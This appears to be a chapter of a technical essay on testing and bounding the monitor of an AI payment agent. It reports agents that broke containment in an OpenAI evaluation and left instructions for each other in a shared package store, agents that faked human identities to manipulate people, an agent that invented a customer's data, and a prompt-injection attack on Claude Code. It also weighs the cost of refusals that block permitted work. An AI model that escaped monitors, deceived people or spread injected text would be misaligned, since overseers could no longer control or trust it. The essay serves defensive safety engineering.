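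| Propose a payment to an account that the company keeps off the list for tests | Refusal, and no payment at the bank | The monitor is applying the right policy |
| With £9,900 spent, propose two payments of £100 at once | One payment | The monitor checks and counts in a single operation |
| Stop the monitor, then propose a permitted payment | No payment | Tools refuse to act without the monitor |
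| Change the policy file from the agent's account | The file stays the same | The agent can't alter the monitor |
| Use a faulty copy of the payment tool that pays the wrong account | An alarm when someone compares the bank's records with the monitor's | Somebody would notice a wrong description |

A blocked attempt is evidence that a restriction works only if the same attempt would succeed without it. If the bank's practice server is down, every forbidden payment fails and the monitor appears to have blocked them all. The testers should also make a permitted payment through the monitor and confirm that it arrives. For the direct connection, they can make the same attempt from an unrestricted machine and check that it succeeds.

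A monitor can also run correctly with the wrong policy. Someone may have edited a file that the program no longer reads, or the program may have failed to read a new version and kept the old one. The monitor should refuse everything when it has no valid policy, and it should record a hash of the policy it is using with each decision, so that anyone can compare it with the approved version. Attempting a payment to the forbidden test account after every restart and policy change gives a second check.

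The company can check whether its tests would detect a bad policy by deliberately changing the policy and rerunning them. *Agenra*'s developers made 67 such changes and analysed each altered policy. Seven didn't parse. Of the others, five allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked useful work and two did both. The remaining 31 made no difference to whether the analysis could find a forbidden run or a useful one. Some of those 31 may be harmless, but a test suite that checks only for those two kinds of run would miss any harmful ones.

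Fault injection means causing failures deliberately, as Khan's tests did by killing SoundGate during a run. The accounts company could also fill the monitor's disk, cut its connection to the policy store, set its clock back past midnight, or make the bank accept a payment and lose the reply. The daily totals reset at midnight, so if somebody can set the clock back to 23:59 several times, the agent may get several days' allowance in one day.

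Outsiders find flaws that developers miss. Anthropic learned from another company about the leak through its approved domain, and from reports to its disclosure programme about the start-up flaws in its coding agent. It has also published the code of that agent's sandbox for others to examine. Reviewing documents is a poor substitute for such examination. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which scores the strength of a sandbox from 0 to 4 at each of seven layers. A restriction scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, and 4 if it exists because the protected thing isn't in the sandbox. The project has scored 26 products and supplies a program that tests a sandbox's claimed scores, but almost all the published scores come from reading documentation.

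The author also tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public accounts, but couldn't score most of its layers. The network layer seemed to score a 2, meaning that software enforces the restriction but an operator could change it. Under the scheme, a 2 is enough for a network layer to count as protecting against data theft, yet this one had failed.

Someone also has to act when a test fails or a forbidden effect appears in normal use. A team at OpenAI saw disallowed internet access in late May 2026, but evaluations resumed after a related security incident in July because nobody yet understood what it meant for containment. Isolation can make such signs harder to see. Companies that use Claude Cowork found that its virtual machine blocked their security monitoring software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it says is not the same as live monitoring.

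### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the company proposes 3,000 forbidden payments and the monitor refuses them all. If each one has the same probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, 3,000 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. For any large number *n* of trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would have raised the limit to about 0.16%.

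If forbidden payments got through at the 0.1% limit, an agent under attack that proposed ten a day would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through within a year. To show that the yearly chance is below 1%, with the same confidence as for the 0.1% limit, the company would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure.

Published tests of agents are usually far smaller. *Agenra* reports 20 attacks on an agent built on the model Qwen, which sent out the private report in 15 of them. With a monitor, it never did so in 20 runs. The monitor clearly helped, but the upper limit on the leak rate is still 14%. For an agent built on Hermes, leaks fell from one in 20 runs to none, which could easily be chance. In another set of tests, no attack succeeded against any of three configurations of Claude in 18 runs each, even without a monitor, so those tests can't show whether the monitor helps.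 One configuration encountered the attack in only 12 of its 18 runs, so its upper limit is 22% instead of 15%.

The Qwen and Hermes tests also used the first version of the report policy, which let the agent send unrelated public text. No live attack exploited this flaw, so the live runs did not reveal it. When the developers replayed calls they had captured from the agents, the policy allowed five that it should have refused.

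### Why the limit doesn't transfer

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 trials consist of 60 scenarios repeated 50 times, and each scenario always turns out the same way, the company has only 60 independent results and the upper limit is about 4.9%. Varying the wording of each attack helps only if the variations could change the outcome.

It also assumes that future proposals resemble the tested ones. Suppose a fault in the monitor's code lets through one forbidden payment in a million. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen proposals would miss the fault 99.7% of the time. An attacker who has read the code might find it on the first attempt, and an agent that learns from each refusal may need only a few more. The 0.1% rate therefore applies only to proposals chosen the way the tests chose them, and an adversary will choose differently.

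Neither assumption held in OpenAI's incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, so a discovery in one run helped the others. Their activity was also far from typical of the evaluation. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A containment test that used only tasks the agents could complete would probably have produced results that looked much safer.

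The old limit does not apply to a new model, because *p* was the failure rate with the old one. A new model may easily find a route that no tested model found in 3,000 trials. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident, so testing even an earlier version of that model could have given a misleading result. OpenAI now says that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems.

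The company should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, and give the testers the monitor's source code, the policy and time to adapt. It should also prefer restrictions that it can check without running the agent. For example, an inspection can confirm that the agent's machine has no network device and no bank password, and a more capable model doesn't change either fact.

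## Choosing how tight the bound should be

A monitor that passes every test can still let the company lose money on payments the policy permits. It can also refuse a payment the company needed to make. The same limits determine both outcomes, so whoever writes the policy has to weigh the harm each limit still allows against the work it prevents.

### Harm through permitted actions

The daily limit doesn't stop the accounts agent from paying £10,000 in false invoices every working day for a month. Over 20 working days the company would lose £200,000, even though every payment satisfied the policy.

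A monitor can track any total that someone has thought to limit, but harmful combinations of different actions are harder to foresee. An agent allowed to read salary records and post on the staff noticeboard can do harm only if it posts after reading. The company can forbid that sequence, but someone has to notice the risk first. For an agent with 30 tools, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to check.

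The monitor's log may not reveal the harm either. Anthropic points out that when a prompt injection causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Messages can do harm through the people who read them. Moody (2026) reports in Techdirt that agents in a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. Moody also describes OpenAI agents that edited an old German-language wiki under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. If the accounts agent can write to staff, it can tell an employee that the director has approved a new supplier. If the employee then adds the supplier's account to the list, the next payment to it passes every check. The company can restrict the agent to fixed wording, such as "We have paid invoice 4471", but then the agent can't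 answer a supplier's question.

Agents can also influence one another through a service they are all allowed to use. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, a post by the cryptographer Green (2026), discusses the OpenAI incident, in which agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of software packages. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green notes that the agents left instructions for each other in this store, which changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, because a text can take over one agent, which can then pass the text to the next. The same conditions would exist among personal agents that share email, Slack or documents. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-replicating injections, though nobody has yet seen one outside tests.

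This argument doesn't affect the soundness theorem, which covers every proposal, including one that another agent suggested. If the company's email agent passes on a malicious note, the accounts agent still can't pay an unlisted account. But the company can no longer treat its agents' failures as independent. If it runs ten payment agents with a limit of £10,000 each, one text that reaches them all could cost £100,000 in a day. Joshua Joseph, interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, similarly describes swarms of fairly low-risk agents that become harmful only over time and in aggregate. The company should therefore set one combined limit for all its payment agents and treat text from its own agents as untrusted.

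### Proposals to bound harm itself

Some researchers would rather bound the harm than the actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including every future effect that matters for safety.
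- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the accounts agent, the specification might be that the company loses no more than £10,000 a year to fraud. The world model would then have to cover which suppliers might cheat, how staff respond to messages and how soon anyone notices a false invoice.

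Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in any context. The accounts policy is at about level 3, which is for hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, and the highest level uses no model because the specification must hold in all possible worlds. The soundness theorem is close to that level, since it assumes nothing about the world beyond the enforcement path. It needs no other assumptions because it covers only effects, not the harm that follows from them.

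Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. People wouldn't need to understand such a system, because they could require a safety proof with each action it recommends. An agent could easily prove that a payment is within the limits, but to prove that a message to a supplier will do no harm, it would need a model of the supplier.

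Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. This objection is weaker because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current theories are very accurate in some domains and a specification can require the system to stay within them. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers substantially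 overclaim.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. A 99% guarantee over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about 300,000 error-free trials that resemble future use.

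Their second reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This inference is doubtful, because a model accurate enough for an attacker to carry out one harmful plan may not be accurate enough for a verifier to rule out all of them.

The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model only makes them visible. That is true, but some strategies assume much less than others. The company has to believe that the enforcement path works before it can trust a £10,000 limit, and a bound on fraud also requires it to believe a theory of how suppliers and fraudsters behave.

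People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could give each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and that the verifier could check them all. No message will pass if the set includes everything an employee might do after reading it, but if the set omits the possibility that the employee believes a false message, the proof won't cover that important case. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as settings become more open, and suggest using simpler proxies for ideas such as harm. A spending limit is one such proxy.

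Since then, verification has advanced more than specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method turned a learned addition algorithm into Python code. His group then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. He wants the law to forbid AGI without quantitative safety bounds. But Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8–34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. A company that wants a guarantee today will probably have to limit the agent's actions and judge for itself what harm they could do.

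### What blocking costs

Dantas and colleagues also report that even when enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, agents in most settings completed under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule. Nobody has replicated this result, and it doesn't show that blocking caused the low completion rate.

In that study, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 simulated customer-service sessions from a benchmark called τ-bench. The agents handled 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some agents acted directly. Others had a verifier, which was the same language model with a different prompt, and one version of the verifier also received the company's rules. These are the results without a verifier and with the version that had the rules:

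| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked them. The verifier caught 94% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed on retail tasks. But if it rejected three attempts in a row, the program carried out the third anyway, so the verifier wasn't a sound monitor. The program did this in only 28 sessions.

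Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks involved invented data. In one session, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent made up a name and postcode. The tool accepted them, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result. Every successful retail session of the unguarded GPT-OSS-20B agent broke the rules, so a sound monitor with such a check would have stopped them all. Completion would have fallen from 21.2% to zero unless the agent then found a permitted way to finish.

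The verifier more clearly increased computation, since agents with one used 2.0–2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better from a refusal.

*OSGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail on an agent that operates a computer, using tasks the agent could already complete but with a safety risk added. The guardrail cut unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%. Safe completions stayed at 62.2% because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success but stopped another run that had succeeded safely without it.

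Stricter rules can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything the policy didn't clearly permit, it completed about half as many ordinary tasks. CaMeL's score also halved in one comparison when its policy checks were on.

A refusal can even make an attack worse. Willison describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the automatic mode of Claude Code. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier refused the command. A policy should therefore leave the agent a way to stop what it has started. For example, it could let the accounts agent cancel a pending payment even after the agent has used up its daily limit, as long as cancelling doesn't restore any of that limit.

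### Asking a person

When fixed rules can't settle a case, the monitor can refer it to a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve about 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To judge its reviewers, a company needs to know how often they approve harmful requests. It can measure this by adding test requests that reviewers should refuse but that do no harm if approved.

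One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude Code write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default, and requests fell by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting helps with a long coding task, but a bank payment may be complete before anyone reacts.

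Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. Anthropic decided that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and recommends that administrators set fixed boundaries for them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people develop a habit of approving without reading. It advises requiring a new approval each time an agent's action would break an isolation rule, because one approval shouldn't cover later actions.

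Suppose the company lets the agent make payments above £2,000 if a manager approves the exact account and amount. The soundness theorem proves that every such payment had a matching approval and that the agent used each approval only once. It doesn't prove that the manager read the invoice or that the invoice was genuine. If managers reject 80% of false invoices, that figure is a measured rate, not a bound.

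Approval can also raise the maximum loss, because it lets the agent make payments that the policy would otherwise forbid. The company needs either to limit approved payments separately or to have staff make them. Trusted code should also write each approval request from the invoice and payment details, so that the agent can't persuade the manager with its own account of them.

### Setting the accounts agent's limits

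Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. The consultancy guide Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* describes sandboxing as a choice between what an agent may access and what its owner is willing to lose. The company can make that choice in five steps:

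1. Assume that an attacker controls the agent, and list the worst it could do with each permitted action.
2. Find out whether the company could undo the damage, and how long it would take to notice.
3. Set limits so that the company could survive the worst case.
4. Run past work through the proposed limits to see how much they would block.
5. Add a limit that still holds if the monitor fails.

The first two steps might give these rules:

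| Action | Worst case | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a listed supplier | £10,000 a day goes on false invoices | Sometimes, if the supplier is honest | Allow within the limits |
| Tell a supplier about a payment | The supplier acts on a false statement | Usually not | Allow fixed wording only |
| Archive an invoice | A bill goes unpaid until someone finds it | Yes | Allow, and show staff a list |
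| Delete an invoice | The company loses the record | Only from a backup | Refuse |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a thief | Rarely | Refuse, and leave it to staff |

Claude Cowork applies the same idea to files. One setting lets the agent read and write in a folder but not delete anything.

For the third step, £10,000 is the most the agent can lose in one calendar day, but the total depends on when somebody notices. Suppose staff check all payments at 9:00 each working day, recognise any false one and stop the agent immediately:

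| When the agent may pay | Most it can pay between checks |
|---|---|
| At any time | £20,000 overnight, or £40,000 over a weekend |
| On working days only | £20,000 |
| From 9:00 to 17:00 on working days | £10,000, if nobody misses a check |
| Each day, only after staff confirm that they have checked all earlier payments | £10,000, even if somebody misses a check |

The weekend figure is £40,000 because the agent can use a full allowance on Friday after the check, on Saturday, on Sunday and on Monday before 9:00. The last rule is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it. If nobody confirms the check, the agent stops paying.

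Staff may not recognise a false invoice from a listed supplier until the end of the month. A limit for each supplier reduces this risk. If it is £3,000 per month, and *k* suppliers send false invoices for *D* working days in the same month, the loss is at most

min(£10,000 × *D*, £3,000 × *k*).

One dishonest supplier could then take £3,000 in a month instead of £200,000. If all 40 were dishonest for 20 days, the loss could reach £120,000, so the company may also want a monthly total.

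The fourth step shows which limits are worth their cost. Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a year and staff spend ten minutes on each one the agent can't pay. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Policy | Maximum loss in a day | Invoices left for staff each year | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current limits | £10,000 | 200 | 33 hours |
| At most £500 per payment | £5,000 | 800 | 133 hours |
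| At most £5,000 per day | £5,000 | 250 | 42 hours |

Both changes halve the maximum daily loss, but lowering the limit per payment creates twelve times as much extra work as lowering the daily total. The company can find such differences by replaying old invoices, though a replay won't show how the agent would react to the new refusals.

The first four steps limit the loss only while the monitor's premises hold. For larger losses, the company can adapt Dalrymple and colleagues' societal risk curve, which sets how often society will accept harms of each size. The company might accept a £10,000 loss once in ten years but a £100,000 loss only once in a thousand. No daily limit in the monitor can meet the second target if there is a 1% chance each year that the agent finds an unmonitored route to the main bank account.

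A separate account can limit how much money the agent takes even if it bypasses the monitor. If the agent's invoices usually come to about £15,000 a week, staff could top up an account to £20,000 every Monday and give the agent access to no other account. The bank would refuse to pay out more than the balance, so the agent couldn't take more than £20,000 between top-ups. This works only if the account has no overdraft and the agent can't trigger a top-up or persuade someone to make one.
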